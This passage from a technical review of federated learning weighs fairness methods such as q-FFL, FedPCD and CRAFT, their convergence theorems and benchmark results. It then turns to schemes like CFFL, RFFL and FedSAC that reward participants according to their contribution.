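With 100 participants, H = 10 and ρ = 0.05, that is 43 participants instead of 5. FedFV uses its stored updates after dealing with the conflicts within the round. For each recent round, it adds up the stored updates that conflict with the new combined update and projects that update against their sum. It works from the oldest round to the newest so that the most recent updates have the most effect.

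A stored update can point the wrong way if the model has moved since the participant computed it. Suppose B last took part at w = 0.1, when its update pointed upwards, towards its optimum at w = 1. If other participants have since pushed the model to w = 1.2, B would benefit from a lower w, but its stored update would still raise w. In a large network, this can happen along any of millions of parameters. Scaling the updates to length 1 makes the problem worse, because it removes information about how far each participant was from its optimum.

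A longer window covers more participants but relies on older information. It also adds conditions to the quadratic program, which become harder to satisfy together as their number grows. Irshaid and colleagues give this as the reason larger values of τ worked best without stored updates. The method also reduces privacy because the server has to see each participant's update separately. This rules out secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of the updates to the server.

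### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Each of these papers proves that its method converges, but under conditions that are often stricter than those of its experiments:

| Method | Main assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Agnostic federated learning | Convex losses and a bounded set of parameters | The averaged model approaches the lowest worst-mixture loss |
| FedMGDA+ | Smooth losses whose slopes are bounded, one local step per round, and random variation in the combined update that fades fast enough during training | The model comes close to a Pareto-stationary point |
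| FedFV | Smooth, convex losses, and either two types of participant or a corrected update that is no longer than the average and within 60 degrees of it | The model reaches a Pareto-stationary point or the minimum of the average loss |
| CRAFT | Smooth losses, all participants in every round, no random batches, bounded gradients and updates, and conditions that some direction can meet | The slope of the average loss shrinks, up to an error that grows with the number of local steps |
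| FedPCD | Smooth losses, all participants in every round, no random batches, no stored updates, and an alignment with every participant that stays above a fixed positive level | The slope of every participant's loss shrinks to zero |

Neural network losses are not convex, so they can have local minima higher than the lowest one. The theorems for CRAFT and FedPCD do not assume convexity, but they require all participants in every round. Irshaid and colleagues ran their experiments with 5 or 10 of 100 participants and with stored updates.

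FedPCD's conclusion is the strongest because its last assumption is so demanding. The slope of every participant's loss can go to zero only if some model, or at least a sequence of models, leaves no participant with a direction in which to improve. No such model w exists for A and B. The assumption fails between 0 and 1, where their updates point in opposite directions and no step can help both. Irshaid and colleagues state that the theorem does not apply to arbitrary differences between participants and does not guarantee a steady fall in each participant's loss or any particular accuracy.

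None of the four theorems about changing directions guarantees that the participants' final losses will be similar. The agnostic theorem is the closest to such a guarantee because it concerns the worst mixture, but it bounds only the loss on the training data. The separate bound covers the worst-served participant's loss on new data, but it is loose for small participants.

FedMGDA+ guarantees that no participant in a round will be worse off only if the steps are small enough and the updates are accurate. Hu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by measuring each participant's training loss before and after every round. With batches of ten images, some participants' losses rose, because updates from small batches are noisy estimates of the direction that would reduce the loss. When participants used all their data in each local step and the step size shrank over time, the share whose loss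 did not rise approached 100%.

Local training adds another source of error. After many local steps, an update is the sum of gradients computed at a series of different models, and it may point in a quite different direction from the gradient at the model the server sent out. In the UPGrad experiments, a local epoch on the Dirichlet split of CIFAR-10 took 62 steps on average. UPGrad's combined update opposed none of the updates the server received, but *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* reports that this guarantee did not extend to the participants' true gradients. A server can therefore remove every conflict among the updates it receives and still make the model worse for a participant in that round.

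## What does more even accuracy cost on average?

Early evidence suggested that the cost is small. In 2019 Li and colleagues compared q-FFL, which gives more weight to participants with high losses, with the ordinary objective on four datasets. Each cell shows the result with the ordinary objective, then with q-FFL:

| Dataset | q | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-10% accuracy (%) | Best-10% accuracy (%) | Variance |
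|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 5 | 87.3 → 87.7 | 43.0 → 69.9 | 95.7 → 94.0 | 291 → 48 |
| Synthetic | 1 | 80.8 → 79.0 | 18.8 → 31.1 | 100 → 100 | 724 → 472 |
| Tweets | 1 | 65.1 → 66.5 | 15.9 → 23.0 | 100 → 100 | 697 → 509 |
| Shakespeare | 0.001 | 51.1 → 52.1 | 39.7 → 42.1 | 72.9 → 69.0 | 82 → 54 |

Average accuracy fell on only one of the four datasets, the synthetic one, where q-FFL lowered it by 1.8 points. On Vehicle, the average stayed about the same, while the worst-served tenth of participants gained 27 points and the best-served tenth lost less than 2. Vehicle is the most favourable of the four cases, however, and its worst tenth is only about two of its 23 sensors. Li and colleagues report that q-FFL reduced variance by 45% on average, but without Vehicle the figure is 32%. The useful values of q ranged from 0.001 to 5.

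A smaller experiment in the same paper shows more clearly which participants lose accuracy. Three participants each hold Fashion-MNIST pictures of one kind of clothing (shirts, pullovers or T-shirts) and train a shared logistic regression, a very simple model. With the ordinary objective, the model recognised 66.0% of shirts, 84.5% of pullovers and 85.9% of T-shirts. With the larger of two values of q, it recognised 74.7%, 77.9% and 78.7%. Accuracy rose by almost 9 points for shirts and fell by about 7 for each of the others, which lowered the average from 78.8% to 77.1%. Agnostic federated learning (AFL), which minimises the loss of the worst-served participant, had a similar average of 77.8% but recognised only 71.4% of shirts.

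In a companion test on census records, one participant holds people with doctorates and the other holds everyone else. Accuracy rose from 69.9% to 74.4% for the first and fell from 83.3% to 82.4% for the second. The average over all people fell by 0.9 points because few of them have doctorates, but the average with the two participants weighted equally rose from 76.6% to 78.4%.

### Newer methods on harder splits

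Irshaid and colleagues published a much larger comparison in October 2026. They tested their own method, FedPCD, against ten others in 18 settings, which combined three image datasets, three Dirichlet splits and two participation rates. They ran each setting five times, and within a run every method had the same data division, the same starting model and the same sequence of participants. These are the results on CIFAR-10 in the hardest setting, with α = 0.01 and 5 of 100 participants per round:

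| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Worst-10% accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 48.1 | 19.6 | 18.7 |
| AFL | 26.8 | 18.5 | 7.2 |
| q-FFL | 50.6 | 17.2 | 24.0 |
| FedMGDA+ | 39.4 | 13.9 | 16.1 |
| FedFV | 61.5 | 15.5 | 33.9 |
| CRAFT | 65.1 | 15.5 | 32.0 |
| FedLF | 65.6 | 13.0 | 38.6 |
| FedPCD | 71.9 | about 10 | 52.9 |

Compared with FedAvg, the four methods at the bottom of the table show no sign of a trade-off between average accuracy and evenness. All four have a higher mean, a smaller spread and higher accuracy for the worst tenth of participants. FedPCD is more accurate for its worst tenth than FedAvg is for its average participant.

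AFL did worst for the participants it is meant to protect, with a worst-10% accuracy 12 points below FedAvg's. Its mean accuracy is also 21 points lower. Low participation is a likely reason. Li and colleagues tested AFL with all participants training in every round, but here only five train in each round, so the server's weights for the other 95 soon become outdated. FedMGDA+ has a smaller spread than FedAvg, but its mean is lower and its worst-10% accuracy is slightly lower.

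q-FFL helped in this setting, but hardly at all in the other five on CIFAR-10. There it lowered the mean by 0.7 to 1.1 points, while worst-10% accuracy changed by between −1.2 and +0.9. The large gain on the Vehicle data therefore does not seem to carry over to neural networks trained with few participants per round.

On CIFAR-100, the spread in accuracy between participants is a poor guide to fairness. AFL had the smallest spread because it was inaccurate for everyone, and a larger spread can accompany gains for the worst-served participants. With α = 0.1 and five participants per round, FedPCD raised mean accuracy from FedAvg's 14.4% to 28.2% and worst-10% accuracy from 5.2% to 16.7%, yet its standard deviation was a point higher.

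FedPCD had the highest mean accuracy in all 18 settings and the highest worst-10% accuracy in 17, but the comparison favours it somewhat. Its results use the best of six values of τ, the progress it requires for each participant, and that value can differ between settings. For each of the other methods, Irshaid and colleagues tried at most three values of the main parameter and fixed the choice once per dataset. This makes little difference in the setting above, where FedPCD with τ = 0.02 still reaches 52.4% for the worst tenth. With ten participants per round, however, FedPCD at that τ and FedLF are practically tied, with means of 74.8% and 74.6% and worst-10% accuracies of 56.7% and 56.9%.

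The one exception among the 18 settings looks like a mild trade-off. On Fashion-MNIST with α = 0.01 and ten participants per round, FedLF had a mean accuracy of 87.0% and a worst-10% accuracy of 65.7%, while FedPCD reached at best 87.9% and 63.2%. Choosing FedLF over FedPCD would therefore lower mean accuracy by about one point and raise worst-10% accuracy by 2.5 points.

### When the trade-off is real

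Kharaghani, Dadras and Löfstedt (2025), in *FAIRVAR*, analyse when a demand for evenness changes the best model. They study, among others, an objective that adds a penalty for unequal losses to the mean loss:

L(w) = F(w) + (λ/2K) Σ_k (F_k(w) − F(w))².

Here F is the plain mean of the K participants' losses, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The minimum of L provably never has a higher variance of losses than the minimum of F. Its mean loss also can't be lower, because the minimum of F has the lowest mean loss of any model. So if training finds the exact minimum, making the losses more even either leaves the average training loss unchanged or raises it.

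It stays unchanged if all participants have the same loss or the same gradient at the minimum of F. A participant's gradient gives the direction in which its loss rises fastest and how steeply it rises. The gradients sum to zero at that point, so if they are all the same, each is zero. No participant could then improve its loss by a small change to the model, and one model suits everybody. The trade-off arises when participants have different losses and would need to change the model in different directions to reduce them. Kharaghani and colleagues give several sufficient conditions, such as one participant with a nonzero gradient having a different loss from every other participant with a nonzero gradient.

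The earlier example with one parameter shows how much evening out the losses can raise their mean. Participant A has the loss w², and B, whose data are noisy, has the loss (w − 1)² + 0.3. With equal weights, the mean loss is lowest at w = 0.5, where A's loss is 0.25, B's is 0.55 and the mean is 0.400. A penalty with λ = 2 moves the model to w = 0.575, which halves the gap between the two losses from 0.30 to 0.15 and raises the mean only to 0.406. Closing the gap completely requires w = 0.65 and raises the mean to 0.423, so closing the second half of the gap raises the mean three times as much as closing the first half.

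The first steps toward more even accuracy raise the mean loss very little, because the mean loss is flat at its minimum. A small move away from the minimum raises the mean loss in proportion to the square of the move, while the gap between participants shrinks in proportion to the move itself. This may be why q-FFL could even out accuracy on the Vehicle data with almost no drop in average accuracy. It also suggests that complete equality is usually not worth the increase in mean loss.

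The drop in average accuracy also depends on the size of the model. A logistic regression has limited capacity to distinguish shirts from T-shirts, so an adjustment that helps it recognise one tends to make it worse at recognising the other. A larger network could learn finer distinctions and might serve all three participants better. The drop in that experiment is real for logistic regression, but it doesn't prove that shirts and T-shirts need different models.

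### When both averages and evenness can improve

These results concern the exact minimum of the training loss, and FedAvg can stop far from it. In the comparison by Irshaid and colleagues, the same network reached 48.1% accuracy with FedAvg and 71.9% with FedPCD at α = 0.01, and 77.0% with FedPCD at the milder split of α = 1. The network can therefore recognise the ten classes much better than it did with FedAvg at α = 0.01. FedPCD matched FedAvg's final accuracy after 110 of 500 rounds, which also suggests that FedAvg's main problem is slow or unstable training.

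Wang and colleagues, who developed CRAFT, found a similar pattern with 1,000 participants. On handwritten characters, CRAFT raised mean accuracy from FedAvg's 57.0% to 70.6%, worst-10% accuracy from 30.5% to 47.4%, and best-10% accuracy from 77.6% to 87.8%. The standard deviation fell from 13.6 to 11.5 points. On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.1 and a deeper network, mean accuracy rose from 35.6% to 80.6% and worst-10% accuracy from 1.5% to 47.9%.

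FedAvgM, a version of FedAvg with momentum on the server, also did well on the handwritten characters. Momentum carries part of the previous rounds' updates into the current one and isn't designed to treat participants fairly. FedAvgM raised the mean to 65.5% and worst-10% accuracy to 40.8%, better than every tested fairness method except CRAFT. On CIFAR-10, though, it raised worst-10% accuracy only to 4.0%, and the standard deviation grew from 19.5 to 24.1 points, so steadier training doesn't always help participants equally.

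Kharaghani and colleagues also saw accuracy and evenness improve together, in experiments where all participants trained in every round. One of their methods, FairGrad, penalises differences between the participants' gradients. On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.05, it raised mean accuracy from 90.3% to 92.2% and cut the variance by 37%. A more exact version raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 66.7% to 70.8% at α = 0.1 and cut the variance by 20%. By the argument above, such a penalty cannot lower the best attainable training loss, so the gains must come from better training or from a model that copes better with new images. The direct penalty on unequal losses had smaller effects. In its simpler version on CIFAR-100, it cut the variance by 8 to 12% while mean accuracy changed by between −0.5 and +0.9 points. (In these experiments, accuracy on CIFAR-10 is higher on more uneven splits, the opposite of what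 Irshaid and colleagues found, so the two sets of accuracies are not comparable.)

### How much does removing conflict contribute?

FedPCD's large lead at α = 0.01 mostly disappears without its stored updates from absent participants. The same happens on milder splits, as these results on CIFAR-10 with ten participants per round show. Each cell gives mean accuracy, then worst-10% accuracy, in per cent:

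| α | FedAvg | FedPCD without stored updates | Full FedPCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 57.5 / 29.9 | 59.3 / 29.7 | 74.8 / 58.0 |
| 0.1 | 64.4 / 43.3 | 65.5 / 44.1 | 75.7 / 61.3 |
| 1 | 72.9 / 63.3 | 73.0 / 63.2 | 77.5 / 69.2 |

Correcting for the remaining conflict raises the mean by at most 1.8 points and barely helps the worst tenth. Relaxing the progress requirement instead, so that the update only has to avoid conflict with each stored or current one, lowers accuracy by just half a point at α = 0.01. No version in this test simply averaged the stored updates, so it is unclear whether a server that stores updates needs to resolve conflicts at all.

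The earlier table fits this pattern. FedFV and FedLF also store updates, and CRAFT starts from the previous round's direction. AFL, q-FFL and FedMGDA+ do neither, and they did little better than FedAvg, or much worse. The problem of absent participants arises when few participants train in each round, and solving it need not lower anyone's accuracy.

*Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* (November 2026) isolates the effect of removing conflict. On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5 and everyone taking part in every round, UPGrad's accuracy averaged 0.92 points higher than FedAvg's and was higher in all ten runs. When half the participants took part in each round, the average gain was 0.04 points, UPGrad was ahead in five of ten runs, and a statistical test ruled out a difference of more than half a point in either direction.

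Equal weighting, which ignores conflict, gained as much, so even the gain with full participation is weak evidence that removing conflict helps. In the main comparison, with 15 runs, UPGrad raised the worst participant's accuracy by 1.6 points, but no fairness gain, including this one, remained significant after correction for the number of tests. UPGrad did not lower average accuracy, but the experiment did not establish that it made accuracy more even.

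UPGrad's updates were up to three times as long as FedAvg's before the study shortened them to match. Longer updates have much the same effect as a higher learning rate. CRAFT does not rescale its updates to the length of FedAvg's, so some of its large lead over FedAvg may come from the length of its steps rather than their direction.

Ordinary training choices can matter more than the aggregation method. On photographs of cats and dogs, UPGrad initially led FedAvg by 0.52 points, but the training procedure was leaving about a fifth of the training images unused. When every image was used, FedAvg's accuracy rose by 6.1 points and UPGrad's advantage shrank to 0.07. Measurements of how fairness affects average accuracy should therefore start from a well-trained baseline, because otherwise repairing an unrelated fault can look like improving fairness with no loss of accuracy.

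### Does a personal model for each participant avoid the cost?

If participants really need different models, the server can stop requiring them all to use the same one. In Ditto, a method from 2021, each participant trains a personal model alongside the shared one, with a penalty that keeps the two close. Writing v for the personal model and w for the shared one, participant k minimises

F_k(v) + (λ/2)‖v − w‖².

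With λ = 0 the participant trains alone, and with a very large λ it ends up with the shared model. In the original version of the example, without noise, size weighting puts the shared model at w = 0.1, where A's loss is 0.01 and B's is 0.81. With λ = 2, A's personal model lies at 0.05 and B's at 0.55. A's loss falls to 0.0025 and B's to about 0.20, so both gain. In practice λ has to be small enough for the model to fit the participant's own data, but large enough to limit overfitting when the participant has little data.

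In Irshaid and colleagues' comparison, Ditto's results are almost the same as FedAvg's. In the hardest CIFAR-10 setting the means are 48.3% and 48.1%, and on Fashion-MNIST the reported figures match to two decimals. Ditto doesn't change how the shared model is trained, so these results are probably for its shared model and don't show whether personal models help.

Personal models should do very well on such uneven data. At α = 0.01, always predicting a participant's most common class would beat even FedPCD's mean accuracy by about 20 points on images like the participant's own. The best shared model in the comparison improved greatly on FedAvg, but most participants who never encounter other classes would still do better without it.

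Personal models can also benefit from a better shared model. Wang and colleagues replaced plain averaging in Ditto with CRAFT's aggregation rule and left the personal training unchanged. Mean accuracy, averaged over a range of learning rates, rose by 6.0% on CIFAR-10 and 32.0% on CIFAR-100 relative to ordinary Ditto. They report only the mean for this experiment, so it is unclear how the gains were divided among participants.

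Another approach is to share part of the network. The participants jointly train an encoder, which turns an image into a list of features, while each keeps its own head, the last layer, which turns those features into an answer. Dehghanpour, Noori and colleagues (2026), in *From Classifier Heads to Encoder Prototypes*, compared ten methods of this general kind with 20 participants on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their own method, HDC-FL, groups participants whose heads are similar and gives each one a mixture of the groups' encoders. PFedCS also looks for similar heads but combines the heads themselves, and IFCA assigns each participant to one group with its own model. The table gives averages over 11 settings, in per cent:

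| Method | Mean accuracy | Worst participant | Worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared encoder, private heads | 83.4 | 77.0 | 79.0 |
| IFCA | 83.6 | 71.3 | 77.6 |
| FedBABU | 87.6 | 55.3 | 73.8 |
| PFedCS | 87.9 | 81.7 | 84.2 |
| HDC-FL | 88.1 | 82.1 | 84.4 |

HDC-FL and PFedCS have higher mean accuracy than the simple version in the first row, and higher accuracy for the worst-served participants. FedBABU, which adds a separate stage of personal training, has nearly the same mean as these two, but its accuracy for the worst-served participant is almost 22 points lower than the simple version's. A personal model can evidently serve a participant badly, and the mean may not reveal this. Because even the simplest method compared has private heads, the table doesn't show how much participants gain over a fully shared model.

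HDC-FL's gain over the simple version depended on the dataset and the split. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the gain was largest when images were rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees depending on the participant, with mean accuracy rising from 86.4% to 91.6%. When each participant had only two of the ten classes, the simple version already reached 97.2%, and HDC-FL reached 96.9%. On CIFAR-100, the gain with the same network was between 5.6 and 8.4 points in all five splits. It was 7.0 points with rotated images and largest when each participant had 30 of the 100 classes.

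Dehghanpour and colleagues also swapped encoders between participants on rotated CIFAR-100 images. An encoder from a participant with the same rotation raised accuracy by 0.8 points on average, while one from a participant with a different rotation lowered it by 3.5 points. These participants therefore did need somewhat different encoders, as in a real trade-off. Separate encoders can still bring only a modest benefit. On rotated CIFAR-10 images, without pretraining, participants using their own latest encoders averaged 77.6%. Accuracy rose to 80.3% with one average encoder for everybody, and to 81.0% with four, one for each rotation.

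A milder form of personalisation does not require participants to train their own models. Li and colleagues suggest training several shared models with different values of q and letting each participant pick the one that does best on its own validation data. They report that this improved performance further. Each participant gets some choice and still benefits from the others' data, because every model is trained across all participants.

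Full personal training carries that risk for classes a participant has not seen. Dehghanpour and colleagues test each participant only on its own mix of classes, so their results cannot show the loss. It could be severe, because training a private head on two classes discourages it from predicting the other eight. If the head never predicted those eight, a model with 97% accuracy on its own two classes would have only about 19% accuracy on a test with all ten in equal numbers.

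The strength of Ditto's penalty affects how much of the shared model's knowledge the personal model retains. Each participant keeps both models, so a hospital could use the personal model for routine patients and the shared one for rare conditions. However, it would first have to recognise which patients have a rare condition, and a personal model trained without any cases of that condition is unlikely to help with that.

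## How can participants who contribute more be given better models?

Ditto and similar methods give participants different models because their data differ. To reward contributions instead, the server must estimate what each participant contributed and hold back part of what the group has learned.

### Partial downloads

CFFL, which Lyu and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this by limiting how much each participant can download. All participants start from the same parameters, but each then keeps its own copy of the model and receives only some of the changes the group makes. A round has four steps:

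1. Each participant trains on its own data and uploads its update, or only the tenth of it with the largest values.
2. The server adds each upload to a model and measures the result's accuracy on a validation set, a collection of labelled examples that the server holds.
3. The server converts these accuracies into reputations and combines the uploads into one aggregate update.
4. Each participant downloads the largest components of the aggregate and adds them to its model, together with its own update. The server first subtracts the participant's own share so that it doesn't count twice.

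If a participant's validation accuracy is a fraction x of the total for all participants, its score is sinh(5x). The hyperbolic sine, sinh, grows faster than its input, so it widens the gap between strong and weak participants. The server averages the score with the participant's previous reputation and rescales all reputations to add up to one. Participant k may then download this share of the aggregate:

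(c_k/c_max) × (n_k/n_max),

where c_k is its reputation and n_k its number of examples. When participants differ in classes instead of size, the number of classes takes the place of n_k.

Suppose five participants have data from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 classes, and their uploads reach validation accuracies of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%. If these accuracies stay the same from round to round, the reputations settle at the values below.

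| Classes | Validation accuracy (%) | Reputation | Download by reputation alone (%) | Download in CFFL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.029 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.093 | 22 | 6 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.171 | 40 | 20 |
| 7 | 70 | 0.278 | 65 | 45 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.429 | 100 | 100 |

Class count strongly affects how much each participant can download. Even if all five validation accuracies were equal, the participant with one class would get only a tenth as much as the participant with ten. In a power-law split (POW), dataset size has the same effect. Since standalone accuracy also tends to rise with size and class count, CFFL partly builds in the ordering that the fairness correlation later checks. The server can't see the data, so in practice it would have to trust the sizes and class counts that participants report.

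### Agreement with the group

Competitors may not agree on a validation set. RFFL, which Xu and Lyu proposed later in 2020, doesn't need one, and it doesn't use dataset sizes or class counts either. The server scales all updates to the same length, weights them by reputation and adds them up. A participant's score is the cosine of the angle between its update and this aggregate. Its new reputation is 95% of the old one plus 5% of the score, and its download share is its reputation divided by the highest reputation.

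Scoring updates by their cosine similarity to the aggregate assumes that good data produce updates pointing in roughly the same direction as the aggregate, while worthless updates point in any direction. But a participant whose update agrees less with the aggregate can be more useful to the group. Suppose participants X and Y have the same data and both upload (1, 0), while Z is the only one with examples of the digit 4 and uploads (0, 1). With equal weights, the aggregate is (0.67, 0.33), and the cosines are 0.89 for X and Y and 0.45 for Z. Z gets half as much credit as X, although the group needs Z to learn the digit 4 and could do without X, whose data Y also has.

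The gap can also grow by itself. Z's lower reputation reduces its weight in the next aggregate, which becomes even less similar to Z's update. If each of the three updates kept its direction from round to round, and reputations started equal and always added up to one, Z's reputation would fall below RFFL's threshold for removal after about 24 rounds. In 2023, Lin, Xu and colleagues reported that existing methods of this kind have a "rich get richer" effect that discourages participants with fewer resources. They studied participants who keep collecting new data, but the feedback in this example would have a similar effect.

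Real updates change direction during training, so a low score need not be permanent. Xu and colleagues, whose 2021 method uses the same cosine score, divided data among three participants by class. The participant with the best data received a low score at first, but it soon recovered.

### The Shapley value of an update

The 2021 method derives its score from the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. Let ν(S) be the value of what a group S achieves together. The Shapley value of participant i is

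φ_i = (1/N!) Σ_π [ν(S_{π,i} ∪ {i}) − ν(S_{π,i})],

where π runs through all N! orders in which N participants could join, and S_{π,i} is the group already present when i arrives. Participants who never add anything get zero, and participants who always add the same amount get the same value. The values add up to ν of the whole group.

Many earlier methods took ν(S) to be the validation accuracy of a model trained by group S. Xu and colleagues instead use the cosine of the angle between the group's combined update and the combined update of all participants. They call the resulting Shapley value the cosine gradient Shapley value.

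In the example with X, Y and Z, Z adds 0.447 to the cosine if it joins first, 0.054 if it joins second (raising it from 0.894 to 0.949) and 0.106 if it joins last. Z's average is therefore 0.20, while X and Y get 0.40 each. Averaging over the orders of joining doesn't solve Z's problem, because the value being divided still measures agreement with the group.

Calculating φ_i exactly requires the value of every possible group of participants, about a thousand groups for 10 participants and a million for 20. Xu and colleagues therefore approximate φ_i by the cosine between participant i's update and the full aggregate, which is the same score that RFFL uses. The approximation works well in this example, where the cosines of X and Z have a ratio of 2 to 1 and their exact values have a ratio of 1.97 to 1.

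The theorem that supports this approximation is much weaker than it looks. It bounds the error, up to a scaling factor, by IΓ², where Γ is the length to which the server scales each update, and every update's inner product with the aggregate must be at least 1/I in size. Contrary to the paper's claim, a smaller Γ does not guarantee a smaller bound, because the inner products also shrink with the square of Γ, and I has to grow as they do. If the weights are non-negative and add up to one, no inner product can exceed Γ², so I is at least 1/Γ² and the bound is at least 1, which is as large as the sum of all the participants' Shapley values.

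The experimental support is better but limited. Xu and colleagues compared the approximation with a common sampling estimate and found it faster and more accurate, but they used random vectors instead of updates from training. The random vectors included no duplicates like X and Y, and no groups of similar vectors like those that participants with similar data would produce.

Computing the cosine score added at most 40% to training time in the experiments, compared with up to twice the training time for CFFL's validation and up to about 140 times for a method that calculates Shapley values from validation accuracy. Estimates of Shapley values can also be unstable, a problem that *FedRandom* (2026) tries to reduce by drawing more samples.

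### How much of the aggregate a participant keeps

Xu and colleagues then turn scores into downloads. The server keeps a moving average r_i of each participant's score and rescales the averages to add up to one. If the model has D parameters, participant i receives the q_i largest components of the aggregate, where

q_i = D × tanh(βr_i) / max_j tanh(βr_j),

rounded down. The server sets all other components to zero, which is called masking. Unlike in CFFL and RFFL, participants don't add their own update separately, so the masked aggregate is the only change to their models in each round.

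The number β, which is at least 1, sets what the paper calls the degree of altruism. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is nearly linear for small inputs and levels off at 1 for large ones. Raising β therefore brings low contributors' rewards closer to those of the top contributors, and if β is infinite, everyone with a positive score receives the full aggregate.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the rule with five participants who each have 600 MNIST images. Two have correct labels, and the other three have random errors in 20%, 40% and 60% of their labels. The table applies the formula to the participants' average scores, which add up to 0.998 and so need almost no rescaling. It also gives the share of components each participant actually kept with β = 1, averaged over the rounds.

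| Wrong labels | Average score | Calculated, β = 1 (%) | Reported, β = 1 (%) | Calculated, β = 2 (%) | Calculated, β = 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.194 | 58 | 65.1 | 62 | 96 |
| 40% | 0.088 | 27 | 32.4 | 29 | 71 |
| 60% | 0.043 | 13 | 17.0 | 14 | 41 |
| None | 0.331 | 97 | 96.5 | 98 | 100 |
| None | 0.342 | 100 | 98.9 | 100 | 100 |

For the participant with 20% wrong labels, tanh(0.194) is 0.192, which is 58% of the highest value, tanh(0.342) = 0.329.

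The calculated shares differ from the reported ones because the server applies the formula in every round, and averaging the resulting ratios is not the same as applying the formula once to average scores. The shares of participants with wrong labels were 4 to 7 points higher than calculated, which would happen if the scores were closer together in some rounds, perhaps early in training. The participant with the highest reputation in a round receives everything, so the reported 98.9% means that the participant with the highest average score did not rank first in every round.

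A participant who receives only the largest 13% of the components loses much less than 87% of the update. If the components followed a normal distribution, the largest 13% would account for about half of the update's squared length, the largest 27% for 74% and the largest 58% for 96%. Participants' models can therefore differ much less than their download shares suggest.

The experiments used values of β from 1 to 2, which hardly changes the downloads. An operator who wants to guarantee everyone a share c of the components needs

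β ≥ ln[(1 + c)/(1 − c)]/(2r),

where r is the lowest reputation. To guarantee half of the components to the participant with a score of 0.043, β would have to be about 13.

### What the fairness theorem guarantees

Xu and colleagues also prove a theorem about the resulting models. Under the following conditions, participant i's model has a loss on the combined training data no higher than participant j's:

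- Participant i's reputation is at least as high as j's.
- In the previous round, i's model was closer to the server's model than j's was, by at least twice the length of i's new download.
- The server's model is near a stationary point, where the slope of the loss is zero, and the loss function meets some regularity conditions.

The second condition assumes much of what the theorem should prove. A participant with a higher reputation should end up closer to the server's model because it downloads more, but the theorem assumes a lead of this size. The theorem also compares participants' reputations rather than their contributions, so it would apply to X and Z as readily as to two participants whose scores reflect how useful their data are. The support for the method therefore comes mainly from its experiments, in which the models' accuracies mostly correlated closely with standalone accuracies.

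### Comparing participants' data with a standard

CFFL can adjust for either dataset size or class count, but participants in a Dirichlet split differ in both. *FedAVE* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by comparing the distribution of a model's losses on a participant's own data with the distribution on the server's validation set. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. If a participant has only fours, the model will tend to have low losses on that participant's data and high losses on the validation set, so the divergence is large.

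The participant's score is its validation accuracy divided by this divergence. The server averages scores over time and uses the tanh rule, but then divides the download by the divergence a second time. If two participants have the same accuracy and divergences of 1 and 2, the first gets the whole aggregate and the second only about a quarter. With divergences of 0.2 and 0.4, the formula would give each more than the whole aggregate, so both would get all of it. The penalty thus depends on the absolute size of the divergences as well as their relative size.

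FedAVE weights updates by dataset size, not reputation, when it combines them. A low score therefore doesn't reduce a participant's influence on the next aggregate, which removes the feedback that hurt Z. But the method still scores data by how closely they resemble the validation set, so a participant with rare and useful data can score badly. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that participants who join late start with low reputations, which makes weaker participants look better than they should.

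### Smaller models instead of partial updates

In FedAvg, all participants start each round from the same model. When they download different parts of the aggregate, they start from different models, which then diverge, and an update that improves one may not improve another. In FedAVE's test on CIFAR-10 with unequal classes (CLA), the models of low contributors became less accurate as training went on.

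In FedSAC (2024), Wang and colleagues therefore keep one shared model on the server and give each participant part of the network itself. The server estimates the importance of each neuron by setting its parameters to zero and measuring how much the loss on a validation set rises. It rescales these importances to add up to 100. A participant with contribution c, here its standalone accuracy as a fraction, may receive neurons with a total importance of

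100 × e^(βc)/e^(βc_max).

With standalone accuracies of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% and β = 3 (a separate setting from the altruism parameter), the totals are 9, 17, 30, 55 and 100.

To build a smaller network, the server removes the most important neurons first. A low contributor therefore gets many unimportant neurons instead of a few important ones, and can train more of the shared model. After local training, the server averages each parameter over only the participants who had it. If only the best contributor has a neuron, the neuron's new parameters come entirely from that participant. If only a low contributor has some knowledge, such as how to recognise fours, that knowledge can enter the shared model only through neurons the server considers less important.

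FedSAC needs every participant's standalone accuracy in advance, which Yu and colleagues consider unrealistic outside experiments. The fairness correlation is also measured against standalone accuracy, so FedSAC builds in the desired ordering even more directly than CFFL does. Yu and colleagues describe FedSAC as not needing a validation set, although it uses one to measure importance.

FedSAC proves that a participant with a higher reputation gets a model whose loss is no higher than that of a participant with a lower reputation. The proof assumes that the loss curves upward by at least μ and at most L in every direction, and that L is no larger than μ. Since L can't be smaller than μ either, the two must be equal. The loss then has the same curvature everywhere and in every direction, so a model closer to the minimum always has a lower loss, but the losses of neural networks do not have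 this shape.

Two later methods also give participants parts of a network. *Aequa* (2025) trains a network that still works when narrowed to, for example, a half or a quarter of its width, and gives wider versions to participants who contribute more. *FedRAC* (2026) arranges the parts so that a higher contributor's network contains everything in a lower contributor's.

### Separate scores for each class

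A single cosine over millions of parameters can hide which classes a participant helps with. *Redefining Contributions* (Tastan, Fares and colleagues, 2024) presents ShapFed, which uses only the network's last layer, where each class has its own set of weights. For each class, the server calculates the cosine between a participant's weights and the combined weights. In an example with four participants and four classes, two participants have only the first two classes and the others have only the last two. Each participant's scores are high for the classes it has and low for the others.

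This would help identify Z, whose score for fours should be high because no one else has any. But ShapFed then rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and averages them over all classes. A participant with a score of 1 for fours and 0 for the other nine digits gets 0.1, whether or not anyone else has fours. The detailed table also reveals to the server roughly which classes each participant has, which some may want to keep private.

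The server uses the average γ_i in two ways. Rescaled so that all participants' values add up to one, it sets the participant's weight in the shared model. Unscaled, it determines the model that the participant gets back:

γ_i × shared model + (1 − γ_i) × participant's own model.

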